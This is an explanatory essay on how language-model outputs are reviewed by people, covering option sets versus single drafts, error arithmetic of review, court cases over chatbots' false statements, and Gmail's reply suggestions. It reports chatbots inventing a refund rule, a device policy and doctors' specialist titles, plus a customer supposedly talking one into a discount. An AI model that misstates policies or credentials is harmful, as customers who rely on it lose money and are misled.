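# Language models that propose options and people who decide

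## What it means for a model to propose and a person to decide

A large language model is a program that is trained on a great deal of text and writes replies, summaries and other documents on request. Companies use such models to answer customers, draft contracts and prepare medical notes, and each company has to decide who has the final say over what the model writes. A system has a human in the loop when a person must act before its output takes effect, a definition that covers quite different products.

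Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel arrived damaged. Under full automation, a model reads the message, looks up the order and sends a refund. The output takes effect before any person sees it, and perhaps no employee ever does. With a single draft, the model writes one reply granting the refund, and an employee approves, edits or rejects it. An option set is two or more candidate outputs shown to a person who picks one. In this case, the model could offer the employee a refund, a replacement or escalation to a supervisor, and nothing is sent until the employee chooses.

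The same model can be used in all three products and make the same mistakes in each. Suppose the shop requires a photograph before it refunds anything over $200, and the model fails to apply the rule. Under full automation, the system pays the refund before anyone checks it. With a single draft, an employee has to notice the mistake in a polite reply that looks finished. With the option set, the employee may think of the photograph while comparing the three remedies, or may click the first one without comparing them.

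### Six ways to divide the work

Meincke and Terwiesch (2025), in *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs*, sorted customer-service workflows into six configurations. Their running example is a hospital patient who wants to know when to stop eating before her operation, when to arrive, and when she can go home.

| Configuration | Who answers the patient | Who checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
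| 1 | An employee | A model, in periodic audits afterwards |
| 2 | An employee | A model, during the conversation |
| 3 | An employee, choosing among several options from a model | The same employee, before answering |
| 4 | An employee, working from one draft by a model | The same employee, before answering |
| 5 | A model | An employee, in real time |
| 6 | A model | Management, in periodic audits afterwards |

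In configurations 1 and 2, the person proposes. If an employee forgets to warn a patient that she cannot drive after surgery, a model following the chat can alert the employee before the conversation ends.

Configuration 3 is the option set. A patient calls with a medical problem, and the hospital's network has hundreds or thousands of providers who differ in expertise, location and free appointments. The model narrows them to a handful. The employee picks one, explains the choice to the patient and is responsible for it. Meincke and Terwiesch argue that language models generate options well but also hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact, so a person should make the final decision.

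The second half of that reason supports any arrangement in which a person comes last, including configuration 4. Only the first half favours several options over one, and how strongly it does so depends on the case. A list of providers helps because more than one could be right, and because the employee may learn something on the phone that the model didn't have, such as that the patient cannot travel far. Several options also help with the damaged parcel if the customer needs the item as a present by Friday. But if shop policy requires a refund for everything under $20, two more options give the employee more to read and a chance to pick wrongly.

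*Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a working customer support system that retrieves company knowledge, generates candidate replies and shows the support employee two of them, which may come from different models. The employee marks the better reply, records whether they used it, judges whether the retrieved knowledge was relevant and adds anything missing. A human expert and a second model then check these annotations for conflicts, and the results go back into training. Choosing between two replies therefore settles the current case and also produces a comparison that later models can learn from. Approving a single draft provides less information, because it doesn't show whether the employee would have preferred another reply.

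In configuration 4, the single draft, the model writes the patient a message with her arrival time, the medicines to take or skip, and the instructions for afterwards. The employee reads it, perhaps changes a few words, and approves it. Meincke and Terwiesch compare this to a radiologist who signs off a report that software drafted from the image. This configuration greatly reduces what they call touch time, the minutes an employee spends on each case.

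If the draft gives the wrong instruction about a blood thinner, the employee will find out only by opening the patient's record, which is part of the work the draft was supposed to save. With configuration 3, the employee doesn't have to search for candidates but still has to judge them. Configuration 4 also saves the writing, but it leaves the employee with proofreading, which is easy to do badly without noticing.

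The last two configurations are harder to label. Meincke and Terwiesch class both as fully automated workflows, yet in their hospital example of configuration 5, an employee must approve each reply before it appears in the chat. The chatbot is still proposing a single draft, but one employee now covers several chatbots at once. They also describe chatbots that call for help when they are uncertain, which is selective automation because the system decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. They introduce all six configurations as having a human in the loop, but then correctly describe configuration 6 as having none. It is full automation with an audit that comes too late for the first customers who get a wrong answer. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised.

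They advise matching the configuration to the task: 1 or 2 for high-risk work, 3 or 4 for complex decisions, and 5 or 6 for large numbers of simple requests. The advice is sensible, but it rests on the two authors' experience with companies, and they give no error rates for any configuration. To get some, they suggest that a company could start with employees answering everything, then test a chatbot on the situations those employees met and estimate how often it would have handled them correctly.

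### The older scale of automation

Engineers distinguished between offering several options and offering one long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, describes ten levels of automation, starting with a human who does the whole task. As paraphrased by GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, the computer helps with options at the second level, also suggests one of them at the third, and at the fourth selects an action that the human may decline to carry out.

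Later versions of the scale changed the wording in a way that matters for option sets. The US Federal Aviation Administration printed one in the *Automation* chapter of its 2003 design standard. At the lowest level, the system offers no assistance. At the next three levels, it offers a complete set of alternatives, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. Above those, it acts once the user approves, and one level higher it gives the user a limited time to veto. At the next three levels, it acts first and then informs the user always, on request, or only if it determines this is necessary. At the top level, it acts with no human intervention. The employee who picks among three remedies for the parcel works near the bottom of this scale, and the employee who approves a finished reply works around the middle.

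A single number per product can mislead, however. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four types of function that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. In the parcel case, the model may read the message and summarise the order history with no supervision, offer three remedies, and then issue whichever refund the employee clicks. The employee controls only the selection. If the summary leaves out that the customer has already received a refund for this order, all three options are based on incomplete information. The paper recommends that designers deciding how far to automate consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its wrong decisions are, two quantities used in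 the arithmetic below.

The FAA based a rule on similar considerations. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, so it may offer either a set of options or a single draft. In the same standard, the FAA advises against decision aids where the solution is obvious or one alternative clearly dominates, and warns of problems when none of the machine's options fits the situation and the user can't choose anything else.

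That warning applies with more force to language models than to the equipment it was written about. A shop can list all three of its possible remedies, but it can't list every acceptable wording of an apology. A model's three drafts are therefore a small sample, and an employee who finds them all poor needs a way to write a fourth. It is less clear whether people and machines should build the list together. In a laboratory control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that options generated jointly by human and system led to worse performance than options from either alone. Automating the selection of an option improved performance only slightly. The 1999 software did not write prose, so the result is little more than a reason to test a mixed arrangement before trusting it.

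### The arithmetic of review

Whether a reviewer lowers the number of errors depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. Let *f* be the wrong-change rate, the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer turns into errors, as when an employee refuses a refund that the customer was owed. Errors can then reach the customer by two routes. The model is wrong and the reviewer misses it, in a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, or the model is right and the reviewer spoils the output, in a share (1 − *e*)*f*. Adding them gives

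final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose an employee catches 70% of the model's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs (both figures are illustrative). The results for 10,000 complaints, rounded to whole cases, are below.

| Model's error rate | Model errors | Model errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 95 | 245 (2.45%) |
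| 2% | 200 | 60 | 98 | 158 (1.58%) |
| 1.41% | 141 | 42 | 99 | 141 (1.41%) |
| 0.5% | 50 | 15 | 100 | 115 (1.15%) |

Review halves the number of errors when the model has a 5% error rate, but more than doubles it when the model has a 0.5% error rate, even though the same employee reviews equally well in both cases. With the more accurate model, the employee has only 50 errors to find and 9,950 correct outputs to wrongly change.

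Review leaves the number of errors unchanged when the errors it removes, *ec*, equal the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives a break-even error rate of *f*/(*c* + *f*), here 0.01/0.71, or about 1.4%. Below that rate, the shop would make fewer errors by sending the model's output without review. Reviewing the 0.5% model would increase errors overall even if employees caught every mistake, because they would spoil nearly 1% of cases. If they spoiled only 0.2% of correct outputs, the break-even rate would drop to roughly 0.3%, and reviewing the 0.5% model would reduce errors. A shop with a good model may therefore gain more by asking employees for a reason whenever they overrule it than by telling them to look harder.

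Comparisons of this kind also predate language models. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives an expected-value rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The rule requires the probabilities of misses and false alarms for each, the prior probability of a failure, and the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones. In research on legal work, *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) names two rates to measure for any tool and task: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The second is the catch rate. The first is close to 1 − *f* but not exactly equal to it, because an employee who discards a correct draft may write another correct one.

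The formula's weakest assumption is that *c* is a fixed property of the reviewer. A model's errors become rarer as it improves, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. For the 2% model in the table, review with a catch rate of 70% lowers the error rate to 1.58%. If long runs of correct output dull the reviewer's attention and the catch rate falls to 40%, the final error rate is 2.18%, which is worse than with no review.

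Better interfaces do not reliably restore people's ability to catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent, a system that operates a computer through many steps to answer a question. The existing display interleaved a long list of the agent's steps with summaries, and participants using it missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The faster checking is useful, but the added confidence is a concern because reviewers will tell a manager they are doing well whether or not they are catching more errors.

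### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every error the same weight, whether it is a clumsy apology or a refund of $2,000 to the wrong account. With the 0.5% model, review removes 35 of the model's errors per 10,000 cases and adds about 100 of the employee's. Review can still be the right choice if a model error does, on average, nearly three times as much harm as an employee's. This is plausible where the model's rare failures are much more serious than the employee's, but a company would need records of both to know. The calculation should also include the reviewer's time. At one minute per case, reviewing 10,000 outputs of the 5% model takes about 167 hours and avoids 255 errors, or about 39 minutes per error avoided. "That human in the loop is costing a lot of money," Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, adding that the workflow also becomes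 more complicated.

The number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls, if there are more cases. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, a shop that answers more complaints because answering has become easier can give more wrong answers even though its system is more accurate.

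Reviewers cannot find some errors by reading the output. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented court case, which a lawyer can look up, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. A reviewer can find omissions only by redoing the work. Someone who only reads the draft catches close to none of them, and an average catch rate of 70% over all errors can conceal that. A set of options can also omit something important. An employee who is offered refund, replacement and escalation cannot tell from those options that the customer's message also described a cut hand and that the shop should be recalling the product.

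The formula also leaves out who is accountable for the result. Williams describes a model rule that the New York courts adopted in March 2026 and that individual judges may apply. Under it, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases. Their signature certifies that they did this, and a judge may impose sanctions if they did not. A second AI system can help with the checking, but *Flow-by-Flow* argues that where a person is accountable, a person must verify what that system reports. The court rule imposes the same duty on attorneys and on litigants who have no lawyer and use a chatbot because no other help is available, although these litigants are far less likely to recognise an invented case.

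## How Air Canada's chatbot bound the company

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had to leave immediately or had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

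That was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where the policy excluded requests made after the trip. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt paid $794.98 for a flight the next day and later $845.38 for the flight home (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt applied for the reduced rate on November 17. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay the refund.

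Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is the most reliable account of the case, and it contradicts part of what Meincke and Terwiesch write about it. They state that Air Canada had no bereavement fares at the time, but neither side disputed that it did. They also attribute the chatbot's wrong answer to its training on general material, including other airlines' policies. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision does not support that explanation. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after Moffatt had bought both tickets. If it was an older, scripted chatbot, an employee may have written the wrong answer.

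### The tribunal's reasoning

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and rejected it because a chatbot is part of a company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site.

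That left an ordinary claim of negligent misrepresentation, in which a careless false statement causes a loss to someone who relies on it. Moffatt had to prove five things.

| What Moffatt had to show | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed them a duty of care | It did, as a company selling a service to a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply was inconsistent with the airline's policy page |
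| It made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| They reasonably relied on the statement | They had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not |
| Their reliance caused a loss | They would not have flown at the last minute had they known they would pay full fare |

The airline pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another, or why the policy page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. So a company can't rely on a link to the right policy to protect it from a wrong summary of that policy.

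The finding of negligence has less evidence behind it. Air Canada gave Rivers no evidence of how it had tested the chatbot, and it relied on terms in its contract with passengers without producing them. A company that produced test records and the contract might do better. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), suggests that this decision and a later German one may point to courts effectively holding companies strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for what their chatbots tell customers. But Rivers still required Moffatt to prove negligence, and DLA Piper notes that neither case came from a high-level court.

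Rivers calculated the loss from a figure of about $380 each way, which an Air Canada employee had given Moffatt by phone. After adding taxes and charges, Rivers put the proper cost of the two flights at $979.48, subtracted it from the $1,630.36 Moffatt had supposedly paid, and awarded $650.88 in damages. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

The damages are $20 too low because Rivers made two $10 errors. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, $10 more than Rivers's total. The reduced outbound flight should come to $464.23 ($380 plus $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax), but Rivers has $474.23. With both errors corrected, the damages are $670.88. With all the numbers available, Rivers also changed a correct figure to a wrong one. Moffatt had calculated that they paid $880.36 more than two $380 fares, and Rivers replaced this with $870.36.

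### False statements after Moffatt

Aesthetify, a German company that sells cosmetic treatments, later made a more developed version of Air Canada's argument. Its managing directors are two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, someone asked the company's website chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered to book an appointment. In response to two more questions about their qualifications, it gave two other specialist titles. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and two of the three titles do not exist.

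A consumer association sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation, according to the judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Aesthetify had argued that no person decided on the individual answers, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities. The court agreed that no person had decided on them, but reasoned that the company had decided to run the chatbot and could set limits on what it told customers. After the association's first warning letter, Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that suppresses *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist. The court treated the success of these changes as evidence that the company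 had been in control.

The association could win without showing that a customer had lost money, because German unfair competition law requires only that a misleading statement could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise make. Aesthetify argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the website, but the association won on every point. According to the law firm CMS, the Hamm court permitted an appeal, and its ruling was not yet final in June 2026. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes how another German court rejected a similar defence from Google in June 2026 and found the company liable for its AI search summaries.

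The Aesthetify case is also relevant to the remedy Meincke and Terwiesch draw from Air Canada, having the chatbot work from the company's own documents. Aesthetify told the court that its contractor had used only the company's website texts and answers to common questions, none of which contained a false claim about the two doctors' titles. The association did not concede this, and the court did not need to settle it. If it is true, a chatbot restricted to accurate company material still gave three false answers in a row. Better source material helps when the model would otherwise lack the facts, but it does not ensure that the model's answers will match them.

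DLA Piper found no comparable decision in the United States as of June 2026. But a California statute enacted in 2025, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much others were at fault.

A chatbot's invented policy can harm a company even without a lawsuit. In April 2025, programmers who used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that it logged them out when they switched machines. One of them emailed customer support and got a reply from "Sam" that, according to eWeek, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Sam was a chatbot, and Cursor had no such rule. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologised publicly. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own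 Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report by The Register, the company refunded the developer who had raised the problem and began labelling AI replies in its support email.

### When software makes a deal

Moffatt received compensation for a false statement, which is legally different from enforcing a promise. A contract generally requires an offer, an acceptance and something given in exchange. It doesn't require carelessness, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly can still be bound by an offer the chatbot makes. Damages for misrepresentation should put customers where they would have been without the false statement, while damages for breach of contract should put them where they would have been if the company had kept its promise.

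Rivers measured Moffatt's loss as the difference between the full price and the bereavement fare, so Air Canada had to pay roughly what it would have owed if it had promised the discount. The chatbot's wrong answer therefore became a commitment in practice, though the tribunal never found that the chatbot had made a contract.

US law allows software to form a contract. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms (Massachusetts's version is in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*). A program and a person can also form one. According to the model law's official comment, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and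 use the machine.

Suppose the online shop's chatbot offers a customer a $150 refund if she returns a damaged lamp, and she agrees. The shop cannot get out of the deal just because no employee read the conversation. But section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so the shop could still argue that the message was not a real offer or that she never accepted it.

A Chinese court took a different approach, City News Service reports. A chatbot gave a user named Liang false information, then promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if its content proved wrong. When Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan, the court ruled at first instance that an AI has no legal capacity to express an intention, so its output could not be a binding offer. This obstacle does not arise under the US act, where the intention that counts is that of the people who use the program. Liang might have lost in the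 United States anyway, since a court could doubt that a reasonable person would take such a promise as a serious offer from the developer.

Section 10 of the act deals with mistakes. Suppose a customer wants 10 lamps, types 100, and the shop's chatbot places the order immediately. She can undo the order if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. Once she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the shop that she did not intend the order. She must also follow the shop's reasonable instructions for returning or destroying anything she received, and must not have used the lamps or benefited from them. The parties cannot waive this right by agreement.

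The official comment suggests a screen that shows the customer her order and asks her to confirm it. If the shop adds one and she confirms 100 lamps, she can no longer use this right, although the general law of mistake may still help her. The screen is a small human-in-the-loop step in which the customer does the checking. It suits this kind of mistake because she knows how many lamps she wanted. It would not have helped Moffatt, who could have confirmed his ticket purchase without learning that the refund rule was false.

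This right also doesn't help a company whose chatbot quotes the wrong price, because it belongs to individuals and covers only their own errors. The official comment treats an error by the software as a system error. If the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party may be able to undo the result. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies, which is more likely to release the company if the customer had reason to know that something was wrong. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa discusses a social media post about a customer who supposedly spent an hour talking a British shop's chatbot into an 80% discount. The post is weak evidence that this happened, but if it did, the hour of persuasion would support an argument that the customer knew the price was not genuine.

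A more ordinary price error occurred at BMW Toronto in 2026. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, citing CBC News, reports that Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW back to the dealership after learning that it needed major repairs. "Quinn", which Giacomelli did not know was a chatbot, offered him C$27,162.79, the amount he still owed on the car. A salesperson then phoned to withdraw the offer and said the dealership would pay at most C$20,000.

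It is uncertain whether the two sides had a contract. Giacomelli had replied with a slightly higher figure, and a counteroffer normally counts as a rejection of the original offer. But the chatbot had arranged a meeting with the words "let's lock it in today at 3:30", and a lawyer whom CBC consulted thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place. No court had to decide, because the dealership reinstated the offer after CBC contacted it, paying about $7,000 more than it had wanted to.

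### What an employee would have caught

At BMW Toronto, an employee caught the error, but only after the customer had received the offer. If the chatbot had first shown the salesperson a single draft, the salesperson would probably have known enough about car prices to stop it. The draft would also have contained a clue, because dealers rarely choose a purchase price that matches the customer's loan to the cent. However, the sales manager traced the mistake to a human employee's miscommunication, which led the chatbot to treat the amount owed as the amount on offer. A reviewer who knew nothing about used cars and saw only "approved price: $27,162.79" might have sent the same message.

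Aesthetify's employees would have had an easier task, since anyone who knew the two doctors well would know they were not specialists in plastic surgery. A new receptionist might still have approved "specialist in aesthetic medicine", which sounds like a real title. The company's filter blocks both answers without taking up anyone's time, but it can also spoil correct ones. Aesthetify had advertised other doctors who did hold specialist titles, though some had since left. If a patient asks about one of them, the filter suppresses the word "specialist" even though a truthful answer needs it.

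Air Canada's error would have been harder to notice. Most of the reply was plausible because the airline did offer bereavement fares, and the reply included a deadline and the name of a form. Only the part about people who had already travelled contradicted the policy, and to notice this an employee would have had to remember the rule or open the link. Some employees knew the rule and later told Moffatt that the airline did not accept applications after travel. But Moffatt had spoken to an employee by phone on the day their grandmother died, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. The call is weak evidence about whether a reviewer would have caught the error, since nothing suggests that the employee had seen the chatbot's answer.

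The design of the screen could have helped the employee notice the error. Three drafts that all allowed a claim within 90 days would have given the employee more to read and no reason for doubt. If one draft had required the customer to apply before travelling and another had allowed a claim afterwards, the employee would have known what to look up. Showing the relevant sentence of the policy beside a single draft would have done the same with less reading.

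*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) presents Cursor's case as a warning to companies considering replacing workers with automation. A trained support employee would probably have known that Cursor had no one-device rule, but could not have explained the logouts correctly because the company had not yet found the cause. They apparently came from a software fault that appeared on slow connections. The best available reply was that the company did not know the cause and would investigate, and a set of drafts that each offered a confident explanation would not have included that reply.

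Such reviews are worth their cost only if errors of this size are frequent enough. Suppose an employee costs $30 an hour, takes one minute to check a reply and catches 70% of errors. Each check then costs 50 cents and saves an average of about $568 when the reply contains an error the size of Moffatt's $812.02. Ignoring correct replies that the employee spoils, checking pays for itself if more than about one reply in 1,140 contains such an error. For a $7,000 error in a car purchase, the threshold is about one offer in 2,000, even if each check takes five minutes. The dealership therefore has a good case for sending every purchase offer to a salesperson, while the airline would do better to review replies about refunds than replies about baggage sizes. However, these calculations include only the company's costs. If Moffatt had given up after the first refusal, the wrong answer would have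 cost Air Canada nothing, and Moffatt would have borne the whole loss.

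## How Gmail's Smart Reply produced options that differ

An employee can choose between remedies only if the drafts on the screen contain more than one. Google faced this problem a decade ago with Smart Reply, which showed three short answers below an incoming email, each usable with one tap. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes how the feature worked in Inbox by Gmail, the email app where it was then running. The most probable answers to a message tend to be the same answer in different words, which is still a problem for option sets even though today's models are far stronger.

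### From an incoming email to three buttons

Smart Reply first used a small neural network to estimate the probability that the recipient would answer the message from a phone. If the probability was below a threshold, the app offered no replies. This filtered out newsletters, automatic notices and emails that needed a long or delicate answer, and only about 11% of messages passed.

A second network, trained on pairs of emails and replies, then scored candidate replies by how likely each was as an answer to that email. The network could have composed its own sentences, but Google restricted it to a fixed list drawn from common sentences in users' mail, because real replies can be ungrammatical or rude, such as "your the best!" and "Leave me alone". The system also lowered the scores of replies that would suit almost any email, such as "Yes!"

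Google had already grouped the listed replies by meaning. Its engineers started with about 100 groups, such as one for thanks, and gave each a few example sentences. An algorithm then added sentences with similar wording to these groups and proposed new groups for sentences that fit none of them. Human raters checked the results. Every reply on the final list belonged to exactly one group, which Kannan and colleagues call an intent.

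To choose the three suggestions, the software went down the ranking and skipped any reply whose intent it had already used. The model rarely ranked refusals highly, so the software sometimes added one. If either of the top two replies was a clear yes and none of the top three was a no, it searched the negative replies separately and put the best one in third place. If every candidate was a refusal, it did the same with positive replies.

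For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the ten highest-scoring replies were all acceptances. Smart Reply showed the recipient "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". The first two both accept, so the grouping had evidently put them under different intents. Without the rule about refusals, all three suggestions would have been acceptances.

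In 2016, Smart Reply assisted with 10% of all replies sent from the mobile app. Of the suggestions people used, 45% came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. Kannan and colleagues conclude from the 20% figure that variety was crucial, since the third position usually held the contrasting reply. In a better test, they switched off the variety step and displayed the three highest-scoring replies. The click rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms, a moderate effect. Clicks are an imperfect measure, because they include people who accepted an invitation with one tap when they would otherwise have typed a refusal.

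### What Gmail offers now

Google's *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) announced longer options written by Gemini, the company's language model. In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* introduced their successor, Suggested Replies, which imitate the user's style. According to Google's help pages, these replies can include details from earlier emails, such as flight times, and users can see which emails Gemini drew on and edit the text before sending it. In May 2026, the feature worked only in English, and personal accounts without a paid plan could use it only in the United States, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*.

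The added detail gives the user more to check. With "Sure, I'll be there," the user only has to check that it's the right decision, but a more detailed reply might also state the wrong flight time.

Gmail also makes more use of single drafts than it did in 2016. Its AI Inbox writes one draft for an email that needs a quick reply (Kim, *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*, 2026). Another tool, Help me write, drafts an email from the user's instructions, and Google began extending it to more workplace and school accounts in November (Sood, *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*, 2026). According to company data cited by Fortune (2026), 70% of business users of Help me write took Gemini's suggestion. That figure is a share of users, not emails, so it can't be compared with Smart Reply's 10%.

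Google designed its AI agent, Gemini Spark, to ask the user before sending email. In *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, Gangwar (2026) found signs of an unreleased Gmail feature that would also wait for confirmation.

Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*, built an email tool that combines options with a draft. The user taps a sentence in the incoming email and answers it, with or without using one of several short suggestions. The software can then turn these answers into a complete reply and highlight what it changed. The user can therefore decide what to say before reading a polished message.

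### Why ten drafts can contain one idea

*Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2019) illustrates the problem with two sets of replies to a lunch invitation. The first is "Sure", "No problem!" and "Ok", and the second is "Sure", "Sorry I can't" and "What time?" All six replies are relevant, but only the second set gives the recipient something to decide.

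The same is true of the damaged parcel. If a model drafts a brisk, a warm and a formal refund offer, the employee can choose only the tone. If the customer should have received a replacement, all three drafts are wrong. The set's coverage, the probability that it contains an acceptable option, is therefore little better than a single draft's.

The simplest way to get several drafts is repeated sampling, which means running the model several times on the same prompt. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the texts differ. But the runs are independent, and nothing in one run steers the next away from the same idea. If the model proposes a replacement with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* drafts does so is

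1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 5%, three drafts include a replacement offer about 14% of the time, and ten drafts about 40% of the time. The shop would need 45 drafts to reach 90%, and most would offer refunds.

Measurements suggest that such lopsided probabilities are common. In *GuidedSampling* (2025), models that attempted each question repeatedly used only one concept on 36.4% of the questions. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 128 replies from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, to each of a set of open-ended chat prompts. The replies of adequate quality had a Vendi score of 2.4, which can be read as the effective number of distinct answers.

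Models probably propose similar options partly because of the training that makes them helpful. The people who rate answers during this training tend to prefer familiar text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias, so the model learns to write more familiar text. Better models don't necessarily avoid this problem. When Geng and colleagues compared five sizes of the Qwen 3.5 model, those that followed instructions better gave less varied chat replies under repeated sampling.

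Using models from different companies may not help much either. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver, and called this sameness an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They therefore describe the answers as one dominant idea and many rare ones rather than two clusters.

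Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the original paper exaggerated how similar the answers were. It treated two answers as convergent when their similarity score exceeded 0.8, but between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas in response to one prompt also scored above 0.8. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Still, the original paper's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the sameness remains. The result is encouraging for a shop because the model can produce the rare ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

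### Getting the rarer ideas onto the screen

The easiest way to get more varied options is to ask for a list. When a model writes four remedies in one answer, it can avoid repeating the first three in the fourth because they are already in its context. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared repeated sampling with requesting all candidates at once and with requesting them one after another, with the earlier ones visible. Both kinds of request gave more variety than repeated sampling, at comparable quality.

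Verbalized sampling, a refinement that asks the model to state a probability beside each candidate, seems to add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested it on questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, produced up to 100 answers, a plain request for all answers reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. With a small Llama model, asking for probabilities did slightly better. Geng and colleagues also found that plain lists worked better with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026.

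In their own method, the model first names the decisions that shape an answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. It lists several possibilities for each decision, software picks one at random, and the model takes that pick into account when it lists possibilities for the next decision. With 256 replies per chat prompt from Opus 4.8, this produced 7.1 times the variety of repeated sampling, and about 55 replies gave as much variety as 256 from list prompting. When the model made the picks itself, variety fell by half because it favoured possibilities near the middle of its lists. A shop doesn't need the random picks because an employee chooses. But if the shop lets the model cut a long list down to four, some remedies may disappear because of their position in the list.

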